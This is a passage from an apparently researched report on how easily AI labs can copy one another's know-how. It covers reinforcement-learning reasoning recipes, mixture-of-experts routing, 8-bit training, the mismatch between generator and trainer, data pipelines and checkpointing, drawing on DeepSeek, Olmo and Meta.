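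| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 11.3 | 29.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 27.6 | 49.6 | 0.5 | 13.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 37.2 | 59.5 | 8.6 | 24.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 45.9 | 61.9 | 4.5 | 27.2 |

The learning effect is therefore real and general. Training also did more than make the models favor correct answers they could already give. Even when Mistral Small was allowed as many as 128 attempts at each question, and a question counted as solved if any attempt succeeded, the trained version scored 13 to 30 points higher than the base version.

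The results also support the suspicion about Qwen. In Mistral Small, the share of answers that checked or revised earlier work rose from almost none to about half. The 7- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models did this from the start and changed little. A longer chain of thought in a Qwen reproduction is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning taught the model to reflect. Mistral 7B's answers got longer because many of them had turned into gibberish in several languages, although its score on easy arithmetic problems had risen greatly.

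The best of the ten models reached 27.2 per cent on AIME, far below R1-Zero's 77.9 per cent. Part of the gap comes from the small and fairly easy training set, which Zeng and colleagues chose to keep the recipe simple. In a joint project called DAPO, ByteDance and Tsinghua University kept the recipe but refined the algorithm, and reported about 50 per cent with the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. That is still well short of R1 or o1.

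Some small models did much better through distillation, which means training on the outputs of a stronger model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) lists models that DeepSeek made by training Qwen models on R1's written reasoning. The 32-billion-parameter version scores 72.6 per cent on AIME, and even the 1.5-billion-parameter version scores 28.9, slightly above the best model in *SimpleRL-Zoo*. Sky-T1, built for about $450, also copied a reasoning model. These results are cheap because somebody else has already done the reinforcement learning, so they are weak evidence of how easy it is to rediscover the recipe. A model that learns only by copying is also unlikely to overtake its source.

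### How guessable the recipe was

By the time OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, most of the ingredients were public, so outsiders did not have to guess at an unknown method. In 2022, Zelikman and colleagues had published STaR, in which a model writes out its reasoning, trains on the attempts that end in the right answer, and repeats the process. STaR does not penalize wrong answers, but the central idea is the same. DeepSeek introduced GRPO in a February 2024 paper on a mathematics model.

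Outsiders lacked a reason to believe that this particular method would go so far, and some published evidence favoured other methods. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), from OpenAI, found that a grader trained to judge individual steps was better at picking out correct solutions than one trained only on final answers. Peiyi Wang, one of the two people DeepSeek credits with showing that outcome rewards alone produce long chains of thought, was the first author of a December 2023 paper on rewarding models step by step. According to Zeng and colleagues, DeepSeek's February 2024 paper did not find the gain over many attempts that showed up a year later, and concluded that reinforcement learning mainly moved good answers up the model's existing ranking. The team that would build R1 already had the algorithm at that point, but apparently had no evidence that it could do much more.

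Then OpenAI released o1 and hinted at its use of reinforcement learning, so every lab knew which of its many half-promising ideas deserved a large budget. Within days of the release of DeepSeek's R1, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published "Kimi k1.5: Scaling reinforcement learning with LLMs", a report on its own reasoning model. Neither company had time to copy the other's paper. Epoch AI notes that several labs followed o1 within months, and compares this with AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months despite limited public information.

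DeepSeek accepts that its base model, V3, may have learned indirectly from OpenAI's models, because some web pages in its pre-training data contained answers those models had written. It says it did not include such text on purpose. Those answers may have improved the base model, but they could not have taught it o1's style of reasoning, because the data end in July 2024, before o1 was released.

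These cases are good evidence that capable teams can find the recipe quickly once they know that something like it works. They are much weaker evidence that anyone would have found it as quickly without o1, because every team knew about o1. The longest available test of unaided discovery is the period from STaR in 2022 to o1 in 2024, when no lab outside OpenAI publicly showed results comparable to o1's. But the delay may have been due more to weak base models than to a lack of ideas. If reinforcement learning cannot lift Llama 3.1 8B above 0.2 per cent on AIME, a lab that tried the method on a weak base model in 2022 would have had little reason to continue.

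### What the short version leaves out

The most important thing the recipe leaves out is the base model. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes its success to potential already present in the pre-trained model, whose training data included a great deal of mathematics, code and worked reasoning. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen good answers that the model already produces sometimes. The base model's size matters less here than its training data. In the *SimpleRL-Zoo* results, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and extra training in mathematics finished within about three points of a general Qwen model more than four times as large. By DeepSeek's accounting, the reinforcement learning and the data for R1 used only about $294,000 of GPU time, but they depended on an expensive base model.

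A lab also needs suitable questions. DeepSeek's training set for reasoning had 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles, all with answers that a program could check. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it had no reliable way to mark them. Programming problems took extra work, since contest websites do not publish their tests. For R1, DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs that generated candidate tests. It then discarded tests that correct solutions failed and kept those that caught incorrect solutions.

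The problems also have to be the right difficulty. As the formula for the advantage shows, a model learns nothing from a question it always or never solves. When Zeng and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on hard problems, its answers grew longer but no more accurate, a breakdown they call training collapse. Qwen2.5 7B, by contrast, did worst when trained on the easiest problems. The right set of problems therefore depends on the model, and a lab has to find it by experiment.

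Even the published reward can fail on other models. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for correct formatting as well as correct answers. When Zeng and colleagues enforced a strict format on Llama 3.1 8B, penalizing any answer that broke the rules, training collapsed because the model often reached the right answer but formatted it wrongly. Qwen2.5 7B handled the strict format at first but deteriorated later. Zeng and colleagues also found that the usual first step of fine-tuning on short worked solutions helped Mistral Small early in training but limited the performance it could eventually reach, and that more of this fine-tuning limited it further. A team that knew only the general recipe could easily have made either mistake and blamed the recipe.

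Some of the missing knowledge is a single number. In the first round of reinforcement learning for R1, DeepSeek set ε, the clipping parameter in GRPO, to 10, about 50 times the common value. The ratio of probabilities can then reach 11 before clipping takes effect, and the lower limit, 1 − 10, never matters because the ratio cannot be negative. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the setting as crucial, since a low value discards much of the training signal and a high one can make training unstable. It credits an engineer, Zhibin Gou, with proposing a large value. This is close to a real case of the one-line secret, because the value was hard to guess but anyone who reads the paper can now copy it. A rival that had kept the standard value might have concluded that GRPO was mediocre.

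The engineering is harder to copy, because a lab that reads a description of the training system still has to build it and make it work on its own machines. In each training step, the system generates thousands of long answers, scores them and updates the parameters, and the GPUs must not sit idle between these jobs. DeepSeek keeps spare copies of the experts that receive the most tokens, checks answers in parallel with other work, and clears each model out of GPU memory as soon as its phase ends. The list of contributions credits six people with building this system and dealing with instability at large scale. It also credits Daya Guo with work on keeping reinforcement learning stable in mixture-of-experts models, where small numerical errors may be one cause of instability. DeepSeek also did trial runs on a model with about 30 billion parameters before training the full-sized one.

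The recipe has still spread widely. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), the AI researcher Huan Sun calls R1 "quite influential" and connects it with almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models. DeepSeek acknowledged from the start that the method is only as good as the check on the answers, and this work has had to deal with the same limit. DeepSeek had no dependable automatic check for writing, so it used human-written examples and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps. Checks in software engineering run slowly, so DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on it, and R1 solved 49.2 per cent of the problems on a standard test, compared with 42.0 per cent for the ordinary V3 model.

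Extending the method to such tasks requires environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model can act and a program can score the result. Epoch AI argued in April 2026, drawing on the researcher Nathan Lambert, that distillation cannot fully replace this kind of training. Labs with less computing power will probably still have to build environments and run large-scale reinforcement learning in them. A lab trying to catch up could borrow most of what it needed for contest mathematics, where thousands of problems come with known answers. Applying the same simple method to long practical tasks takes far more work, because the lab has to create both the problems and the checks.

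## Training mixture-of-experts models in low precision

R1 owed much of its success to its base model, V3. DeepSeek built V3 with two techniques that save a great deal of computing power and are hard to get right. V3 is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, so each token passes through only a small part of it. DeepSeek also did most of the training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, while other labs that published their methods generally used 16 bits. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes both techniques at length, and DeepSeek later released much of the code. Other labs' use of this material is a good test of whether a lab can pass on engineering know-how in writing.

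### Sending tokens to experts

A language model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Most layers contain a large network that transforms each vector separately. An MoE layer replaces that network with many smaller ones, called experts. Each MoE layer in V3 has 256 experts, plus a shared expert that processes every token. For each token, a small router scores all 256, and the layer sends the token to the eight highest-scoring experts and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. V3 therefore uses about 5.5 per cent of its parameters on any one token.

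Without correction, the router tends to concentrate tokens on a few experts. An expert that happens to receive more tokens early in training learns more and becomes more useful, so the router sends it still more. Other experts receive few tokens and learn little, so the lab pays for memory to hold parameters that contribute almost nothing.

Uneven loads also waste hardware. Suppose a layer has four experts, each on its own GPU, and eight tokens arrive that each go to two experts. That makes 16 pieces of work, or four per GPU if the load is even. If the loads are 7, 4, 1 and 4 instead, the layer has to wait for the busiest GPU to finish its seven. The four GPUs could have done 28 pieces of work in that time, so 43 per cent of their capacity went unused.

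An older remedy adds a penalty for imbalance to the quantity that training tries to minimise. But then every training step pursues two goals, and a penalty strong enough to even out the loads can make the model worse at predicting text. DeepSeek instead gives each expert i a bias, bᵢ, and the router picks the experts with the highest values of sᵢ + bᵢ, where sᵢ is the token's score for that expert. After each training step,

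bᵢ becomes bᵢ − γ if expert i was overloaded, and bᵢ + γ if it was underloaded

with γ set to 0.001 for most of the run. The bias affects only the choice of experts. The weight of each chosen expert's output still depends on the original score.

In the example above, A is overloaded, C is underloaded, and B and D are exactly at the average. Suppose a token scores 0.62 for A, 0.70 for B, 0.60 for C and 0.20 for D. At first it goes to B and A. If the same imbalance lasts for 11 steps, A's bias falls to −0.011 and C's rises to +0.011. A now totals 0.609 and C totals 0.611, so the token goes to B and C. The layer weights their outputs by the original scores without the biases, 0.70 and 0.60, which gives 54 and 46 per cent. If the token had scored 0.9 for A and 0.2 for C, the same imbalance would have to last about 350 steps to move it from A to C.

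DeepSeek still uses a very small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text. Apart from that, the balancing method is a simple recipe that takes two lines to state, and a competent team could add it to an existing MoE model in a day or so. The rest of the system is much harder to describe briefly.

### Moving tokens between chips

An MoE model of V3's size is too big for one GPU, so engineers spread each layer's experts over many. Each token's vector must travel to the GPUs that hold its chosen experts, and the results must return. This happens in every MoE layer, in both the forward and backward passes.

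*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on V3's successor, calculates how fast a GPU's link must be to keep up with its computation. Let h be the length of a token's vector and d the inner width of an expert. Processing one token in one expert takes 6hd operations and moves 3h bytes, with one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back. That is 2d operations per byte. The transfers can overlap with the computation and add no time if the GPU does at most 2d operations in the time its link takes to carry one byte. For the larger version of V4, d is 3,072, so the limit is 6,144 operations per byte. A GPU that does 2,000 trillion operations a second would therefore need a link carrying about 325 gigabytes a second. Links inside a server can be that fast, but links between servers are usually several times slower.

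DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Communication took about as long as computation, so doing one and then the other would have left the chips' processors idle for about half of each step. DeepSeek sent each token to experts on at most four servers. It also wrote a schedule called DualPipe, which pairs the prediction pass of one batch with the correction pass of another, so that one can compute while the other communicates. It dedicated 20 of each GPU's 132 processing units to communication.

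For V4, DeepSeek removed the four-server limit and rewrote the program that runs an MoE layer. The new program divides the experts into small groups, and while the GPU computes one group, the tokens for the next arrive. DeepSeek reports that it runs ordinary serving 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong programs without this overlap, and up to 1.96 times as fast when response time matters most, such as when generating answers for reinforcement learning.

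### Calculating with eight bits

Computers store fractional numbers in floating-point form, which works like scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, the exponent bits set the range of numbers the format can represent, and the mantissa bits set how finely it can distinguish neighbouring numbers.

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Next number above 1 | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
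| FP8, as used in V3 | 4 | 3 | 1.125 | 448 |
| BF16, the usual training format | 8 | 7 | 1.0078 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16, an older 16-bit format | 5 | 10 | 1.00098 | about 6.6 × 10⁴ |

FP8 numbers take half the memory of BF16 numbers, and current chips multiply them about twice as fast. But FP8 has only eight values between 1 and 2, so 1.05 rounds to 1 and 1.1 rounds to 1.125. Its smallest positive number is about 0.002, and anything much smaller rounds to zero.

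To fit numbers into this range, a program multiplies a whole block of them by a scale factor that brings the largest to about 448, and reverses the scaling afterwards. An outlier in the block can make small values round to zero. If the largest number is 10,000, the factor is 0.0448, so 0.01 becomes 0.00045 and rounds to zero. If the largest number is 1, the factor is 448, so 0.01 becomes 4.48, which rounds to 4.5 and comes back as 0.01004.

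DeepSeek therefore used very small blocks. It scaled the vectors passing through the model 128 numbers at a time and the parameters in 128-by-128 squares, so that an outlier would reduce precision only within its own block. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024), an independent study of 8-bit training, notes that earlier methods had used nothing finer than one scale factor per row. It adds that DeepSeek used the same 8-bit format to compute gradients, whereas earlier work had preferred one with a wider range and even coarser steps.

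Long sums are the other main source of error. Multiplying two large matrices means adding up thousands of products for every number in the result, and a running total with too few digits loses small additions. Suppose the total has 14 binary digits and has reached 4,096. The next value it can hold is 4,096.5, so adding 0.2 leaves it at 4,096. A thousand such additions should bring it to 4,296, but it stays at 4,096. DeepSeek found that the H800 kept only about 14 bits in its running totals when multiplying 8-bit numbers, which could cause an error of nearly 2 per cent in a sum of 4,096 products. Its engineers wrote their own multiplication code, which moves the partial total into a 32-bit register after every four multiply instructions.

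They also kept the most sensitive parts of the model in 16 or 32 bits. These include the table that turns tokens into vectors, the output layer, the attention calculations, the steps that rescale vectors between layers, and the router. The router is sensitive because a small error in it can send a token to a different expert, while a small error in an expert only slightly changes that expert's output.

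With all this in place, the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, stayed within 0.25 per cent of its value in BF16. DeepSeek regards this gap as no larger than the random variation between training runs. Its hardware paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), reports that DeepSeek tested the method on V2 models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters before the main run. Those tests do not directly show how much accuracy V3 lost, because V3 is nearly three times the size of the larger test model.

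These were hard problems even for specialists. *Low-Precision Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, calls DeepSeek-V3 the first successful use of 8-bit training at industrial scale. Nvidia's chips and software had supported the format for some time, but according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, nobody had released a large open model trained that way. Closed labs may have done it earlier without disclosing it. *To FP8 and Back Again* takes DeepSeek's custom code as evidence that earlier methods were not worthwhile, since DeepSeek would otherwise have had no reason to write it. It also warns that any new 8-bit method needs careful checking, because it might match BF16 only on the familiar model designs its developers tested.

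### When the generator and the learner disagree

Reinforcement learning adds a problem that pre-training does not have. One program, built for speed, generates the answers, and another recomputes the probability of every token in them and updates the parameters. Both programs hold the same parameters and should compute the same probabilities, but the probabilities differ slightly.

One reason is that, with rounding, the order of addition can change the result. In BF16, the next number after 1 is 1.0078, so adding 0.003 to 1 gives 1, and adding another 0.003 still gives 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.006, and 1.006 rounds up to 1.0078. The generator works token by token and the trainer processes the whole answer at once, so they group their sums differently. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) describes another cause, in which both programs store their results in BF16 but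 one also rounds the intermediate steps while the other keeps them in 32 bits until the end.

The differences per token are tiny, but they multiply over a whole answer. If the trainer assigned each of 10,000 tokens a probability 0.1 per cent higher than the generator did, its probability for the whole answer would be about 22,000 times higher. Real errors go in both directions and largely cancel, but what remains can make training unstable or stop it working altogether. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of harm in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*. First, the updates are biased because the trainer learns from answers that a slightly different model produced. Second, even if the trainer corrects for that bias, it improves its own version of the model, while users get the generator's version.

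The usual correction weights each token or answer by the ratio of the two probabilities. Weighting single tokens leaves some bias, while weighting whole answers removes it but slows learning because the weights vary so much. Qi and colleagues estimate that existing versions of either method make training about 25 per cent more expensive.

Qi and colleagues propose switching both programs from BF16 to the older FP16, which is eight times as precise, by changing a few lines of code. They first checked whether the format affected a model's ability, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. On the 2024 AIME, with 32 attempts at each question, it scored 29.9 per cent in BF16, 30.9 in FP16 and 28.4 in 32 bits, so extra precision did not noticeably improve its mathematics. Next they had the model write answers without the usual restrictions on unlikely tokens, and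 recomputed the tokens' probabilities in a training program. The two sets of probabilities agreed much more closely in FP16 than in BF16.

Qi and colleagues then ran reinforcement learning with several algorithms, including GRPO, on three families of small models, a 14-billion-parameter model and an MoE model, using two training systems. They report steadier training, faster progress and better final results in FP16. Labs had moved away from FP16 because of its narrow range, but Qi and colleagues argue that the range matters less after pre-training, which has already settled how large a model's internal values get. That is plausible for the models they tested, but a flagship MoE model with extreme internal values might still have trouble with a format whose largest value is about 65,000.

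Rounding can also erase what the model has learned. Reinforcement learning changes each parameter by very small amounts, and the trainer usually sends the new values to the generator in BF16. Near 0.5, BF16 numbers are about 0.004 apart, so a parameter that moves from 0.5 to 0.5001 arrives as 0.5. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) proposes a one-line fix. A related change to prime-rl, a public training library, rounds each number up or down at random, with odds that depend on how close it is to each of the two nearest BF16 values, so that small changes are preserved on average.

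MoE models make the mismatch worse because a tiny numerical difference can change which experts a token goes to. *Miles v0.1* (2026), the report on a public training system, gives the example of a generator that sends a token to experts 2 and 7 while the trainer, with the same parameters, sends it to 2 and 8. The larger version of V4 has 58 layers that choose experts by score, so an answer of 10,000 tokens involves 580,000 of these choices. If one in a thousand came out differently, the trainer would use at least one expert the generator didn't use in 580 of them.

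*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) solves this by having the generator record which experts it chose and the trainer reuse them. An earlier method recorded the experts only when the trainer first processed the answer, so it missed any disagreement between the generator and the trainer. As *T1* (2026) explains, the trainer still weights the recorded experts using its own current scores, so the router can keep learning. For a 10,000-token answer from a model like the larger V4, which uses six experts per token in each layer, the record would contain about 3.5 million entries. It would take up roughly seven megabytes, compared with about 40 kilobytes for the answer's tokens.

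The idea spread quickly. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), published about seven months later, calls it the most important MoE-specific change for stable reinforcement learning. By September 2026, users of Miles could turn it on with a single option. But *PR2* (2026) points out that the router's preferences are supposed to change as the model learns, and that holding it to old choices may keep training from reaching experts the updated router would pick. *Router Drift Control* (2026), published in October, still looks for ways to deal with such changes.

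A more thorough solution is to make the generator and the trainer produce identical results down to the last bit. Qi and colleagues are sceptical of such efforts. They note that one team had promising results from matching its programs by hand, but that this took deep expertise and might not work on another system. Others have made the generator perfectly repeatable, but this is slow and does not help if the trainer consistently produces a different result. For V4, DeepSeek nevertheless set out to make pre-training, reinforcement learning and serving agree bit for bit. It replaced Nvidia's standard matrix library with its own and stopped using a common method of splitting one sum among several processors. It also wrote two versions of the attention program that add numbers in the same order. DeepSeek says that the loss of speed is minimal.

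The remedies for this mismatch range from a few lines of code to a rewrite that probably only a handful of labs could manage. A lab without the engineers for the rewrite can still switch to FP16 and replay the expert choices, which may be good enough. Such know-how gives a lab less of an advantage once somebody finds an easy way to approximate it.

### How far others could copy V3

In August 2024, four months before DeepSeek published its V3 report, Schneider and Hauser (2024) interviewed Shawn Wang, a co-host of the Latent Space podcast, for ChinaTalk in *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast*. They asked whether hackers who stole GPT-4's parameters and read OpenAI's emails would have everything they needed. Wang thought they would not, because the systems for training trillion-parameter models would be very proprietary, a collection of "hard-won expertise" in running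 large clusters and often specific to one lab's machines.

DeepSeek soon contradicted part of this by publishing its expertise. In February 2025 it also released DualPipe; DeepEP, which handles the traffic between experts; and DeepGEMM, its 8-bit multiplication code. A rival with similar Nvidia chips could install them without going through the same trial and error. In July 2025, a little over six months after the V3 report, Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, which it described as similar in design to V3. K2 has about a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token, and 384 experts in each MoE layer, compared with V3's 256.

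K2 is the strongest evidence that publication made this know-how copyable, but Moonshot was already an experienced lab. It had published its own reasoning model in the same week as R1, and outsiders can't tell how many of those six months DeepSeek's report saved. Moonshot had also adapted Muon, a newer method of updating parameters, for training large models. DeepSeek cites that work in its V4 report and used Muon for most of V4, so each lab was able to use what the other published.

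The evidence from other labs is weaker. Mistral (2025) lists Mistral Large 3, from December 2025, as an MoE model with 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active. Those figures are close to V3's but do not show how Mistral trained the model. *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents an open MoE model with 375 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and ranks it first or second among open models on most coding and agentic tests. However much its makers took from V3, more than a few labs can now train a competitive MoE model. We also hear mostly about successes, because a company that tried to copy V3 and failed would have little reason to announce it.

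Wang's point about specific machines still partly holds. DeepSeek made many of its choices to work around the H800's slow links and imprecise totals, and a lab with other chips would need to make different ones. DeepSeek tested V4's new MoE program on both Nvidia and Huawei chips but released the Nvidia version of the code. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes further training of all of V4's parameters on a Huawei cluster, so outside teams can evidently move the model to other hardware, though this is a smaller job than pre-training such a model from scratch.

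Meta's experience is the main counterevidence. In April 2025 it released two Llama 4 models, the first in the Llama series to use MoE (*The Llama 4 Herd*, 2026). Wolfe's *Llama 4* compares their mix of shared and routed experts to V3's. Meta also previewed Behemoth, a much larger model with 2 trillion parameters, 288 billion of them active, but had not released it. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) calls the Llama 4 release "disastrous" and says it led Mark Zuckerberg to rebuild the company's AI organisation.

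*Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025), published in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, gives the fullest account of what went wrong, though its writers present the technical diagnosis as their belief. They list four main causes of Behemoth's failure, one of which concerns MoE routing. Most labs use token-choice routing, as in V3, where the router picks the best experts for each token. According to Patel and colleagues, Meta started with expert-choice routing, which Google had introduced in 2022. There the router picks the best tokens for each expert. If a training pass contains 128,000 tokens, a layer has 128 experts and each token gets one expert on average, every expert receives exactly 1,000 tokens, so the load is even without a bias or a penalty.

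But a model answering a user produces one token at a time, so each expert has only a few tokens to choose from, which is very different from training. When experts choose among all the tokens in a text, the treatment of one token also depends on later ones, which do not exist yet when the model is writing. Developers who use expert-choice routing therefore usually finish training with token-choice routing. Patel and colleagues report that Meta switched partway through the run, and that the resulting model was meaningfully worse than one trained with token choice from the start.

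The other causes on their list would have hurt any kind of model. Meta divided long texts into fixed blocks for attention, which made it hard for the model to follow a chain of thought longer than one block. Midway through the run, it switched to data from its own web crawler before properly testing its methods for cleaning that data. It also adopted some design choices without testing each one separately, and nobody decided which of several competing research directions to follow.

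If this account is right, Meta had enough chips and money, and both Google's recipe and the alternatives had been public for years, but Meta lacked tests that would have shown early on which choices would fail in a very large model. Such tests are a good example of know-how, because they consist of many small habits and measurements that no single paper contains. Llama 4 is weaker evidence on whether a lab could copy V3, though, because Meta had probably settled most of Behemoth's design before DeepSeek published its report in late December 2024.

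### What remained hard in 2026

Much of the difficulty comes back when a lab builds a bigger model, as DeepSeek did with V4. The larger version of V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. DeepSeek kept V3's balancing rule, with the same γ of 0.001, but had to change much of the engineering around it.

Rounding errors in long sums became a problem again when GPUs combined their results. Training splits each batch among many groups of GPUs, which then add up the corrections each has calculated. DeepSeek halved the traffic by sending the corrections for the experts in BF16. Most systems add such numbers a few at a time as they pass from GPU to GPU, and rounding after each addition would have let errors build up. DeepSeek instead had each GPU collect its share of the numbers first and then add them in 32 bits.

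In the later stages of training, DeepSeek also prepared V4's experts to work with parameters stored in 4 bits. This saves memory, but existing chips multiply 4-bit by 8-bit numbers no faster than two 8-bit numbers, so most of the speed gain will require new hardware. Mistral offers its Small 4 model in 8-bit and 4-bit versions. It recommends the 8-bit version for best accuracy and warns that the 4-bit version does worse on long texts.

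The most serious problem was instability in pre-training. V4's loss would suddenly jump, and going back to a saved copy of the model stopped the jumps only temporarily. DeepSeek traced them to extreme values in the MoE layers, which the router seemed to make worse. It capped some of the numbers inside each expert at 10. It also introduced a method it calls Anticipatory Routing, which chooses the experts for each token with a copy of the parameters from some steps earlier and uses the current parameters for the rest of the calculation. This slows training by about 20 per cent, so DeepSeek uses it only when needed. When the system detects a jump, it goes back a short way in training, turns Anticipatory Routing on for a while, and then returns to normal training.

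DeepSeek published both techniques and says it does not yet fully understand why they work. Another lab can copy them and their settings from the report in a few days. But since DeepSeek cannot say what causes the jumps, nobody can be sure the same fixes will hold in a model with a different design or several times as many parameters. A lab that builds such a model will have to find out during its own training run.

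## Data pipelines and the reliability of large training runs

The jumps in V4's loss came from inside the model, but most of the trouble in a long training run comes from the training text or from keeping thousands of chips working together. No short recipe covers either problem. Several teams have published detailed accounts of both, so it is possible to check how much of this know-how outsiders can learn and how quickly it goes out of date.

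### From web pages to a training mix

A data pipeline is the series of programs that turns raw text into the tokens a model trains on. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, has published a complete one for its Olmo 3 models, which have 7 and 32 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. The team used simple rules to remove spam, adult sites, pages not in English, and pages that were very short or repetitive, which left 38.8 billion documents. Deleting exact copies reduced that to 12.8 billion, and deleting near-copies reduced it to 9.8 billion, less than 4 per cent of the original number. Finally, the team removed passages that recur across pages, such as menus and footers, which made up 14 per cent of the remaining text.

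No theory exists for how much of each topic to use, so the team then trained many tiny models, each with 30 million parameters and a different mix of topics, tested them all, and fitted a formula that predicts the scores from the mix. As a rule of thumb, it trains five models per topic, so 24 topics need 120 models. At six operations per parameter per token, and 3 billion tokens per model, training all 120 takes less than a hundredth of one per cent of the computing needed to pre-train the larger Olmo model. The best mix contained far more science and software than the web does. In a check on models with 1 billion parameters, it worsened only 13 of 54 test scores, none by much.

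Small-scale tests can mislead, however. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that filtered web text beats raw Common Crawl when the model is small or the run is short. But a model with 1 billion parameters, trained for long enough, reached its lowest loss on the unfiltered text. A lab that chose its filters using tiny models could therefore discard text that a large model would have learned from. A billion parameters is still very small, and loss doesn't directly measure skill, so this doesn't show that frontier labs should stop filtering. Other evidence favors better filters over no filters. In *CuraWeb* (2026), adding a model-based filter to fixed rules doubled the amount of good text kept, with about the same performance. Removing only exact copies, while leaving in pages that repeat a template in slightly different words, made the trained model clearly worse.

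The largest measured gains in Olmo 3 came during midtraining. In this stage, which followed pre-training on about 6 trillion tokens, the team trained each model on mixes of 100 billion tokens of selected and synthetic text. A shorter stage then taught the models to handle long documents. The scores below are averages over groups of tests, in per cent.

| Model and stage | Maths | Code | Science, multiple choice |
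|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, after pre-training | 23.5 | 19.8 | 64.0 |
| 7B, after midtraining | 59.8 | 31.9 | 67.2 |
| 7B, after long documents | 54.4 | 30.6 | 66.4 |
| 32B, after pre-training | 48.4 | 29.8 | 72.3 |
| 32B, after midtraining | 69.7 | 39.7 | 75.6 |
| 32B, after long documents | 61.4 | 39.7 | 74.3 |

Adding 1.7 per cent more tokens more than doubled the smaller model's maths score. Finding those tokens took a lot of trial and error. To test a candidate dataset, the team usually trained a model briefly on 5 billion tokens of it and 5 billion tokens of web text, then compared the result with a model trained only on web text. For maths alone, it tried 25 sources in 80 such runs and kept five of the sources. It also ran five rounds of trials at the full 100 billion tokens, which showed trade-offs between the datasets. A mix with more maths, code and reasoning scored 3.5 points higher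 in maths than the final mix but 7.8 points lower on multiple-choice questions outside science.

Some of what the team learned would be hard to guess. When it included the special markers that chat models use to separate speakers, the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 49.4 to zero. The model had begun writing the markers into its answers, and the zero was mostly due to the grading program misreading them. When the team used ordinary words instead of the markers, the score fell by only about three points. A team that did not investigate the zero might have thrown out a good dataset.

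Following somebody else's published recipe also gave uneven results. SwallowCode, a collection of Python programs that a language model had rewritten, came with licence restrictions, so the team made its own version using the same two-stage rewriting method. In the standard test, the original raised a programming score by 10.3 points and the copy by only 5.0. The copy reached 13.5 when the team used two and a half times as much of it. A similar copy of a maths dataset did as well as the original.

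Making synthetic examples also takes a strong model. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini wrote many of the worked solutions in Olmo 3's midtraining data, and Alibaba's Qwen models rewrote much of the rest, so even this open pipeline relied on companies with better models. For some tasks, the Olmo team wrote programs that generate problems and check the answers, the simplest kind of training environment. Adding about 250 million tokens of solutions to these problems raised maths and code scores by one or two points. Practical work requires larger environments, and a lab also has to run experiments to find out whether each one helps.

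Olmo 3 32B took 56 days on 1,024 GPUs to go from the start of training to the first tested reasoning model, which would cost about $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. That figure excludes the team's earlier work developing the recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. Rivals can now download the result, but closed labs publish nothing comparable, so outsiders don't know how much better the closed labs' data mixes are.

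### Failures and checkpoints

If each GPU fails on average once every 50,000 hours (nearly six years), a cluster of 16,000 has a failure about every three hours. In pre-training, the GPUs normally combine their corrections after every step, so one failed GPU stops all the others.

Engineers protect a run by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the model and of the running averages that the training algorithm keeps. After a failure, they replace the broken machine, load the last checkpoint and repeat the lost steps. At a typical 12 bytes per parameter, a checkpoint for a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 takes about 8 terabytes. According to *FFTrainer* (2025), saving is slow because the files are too large to write within a single training step and because eight GPUs often share one storage connection, which is slower than the training network.

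Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely means repeating more work after a failure. If a save stalls training for s minutes, a run saves every T minutes, and a failure comes every M minutes on average, then

share of time lost ≈ s/T + T/(2M)

because a failure destroys half an interval of work on average. The loss is smallest when T = √(2sM). With a failure every 180 minutes and a one-minute stall, the best interval is about 19 minutes, and the run loses about 10.5 per cent of its time, not counting restarts. If the system copies the model to ordinary memory in five seconds and writes it to disk in the background, the loss falls to about 3 per cent. If failures come every 18 minutes and a save still takes a minute, it rises to 33 per cent.

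Meta's records show how much practice has helped. In late 2021 it began training OPT-175B, its replication of OpenAI's GPT-3, on 992 GPUs, and it later published the engineers' logbook. Over two months, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and the team replaced more than 100 machines. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a survey's figure that 56 per cent of the training time was spent dealing with failures. In 2024 Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs and counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, one every 3.1 hours. By then software detected most faults and restarted the run. Engineers had to make major interventions only three times, and the cluster spent more than 90 per cent of its time on useful training.

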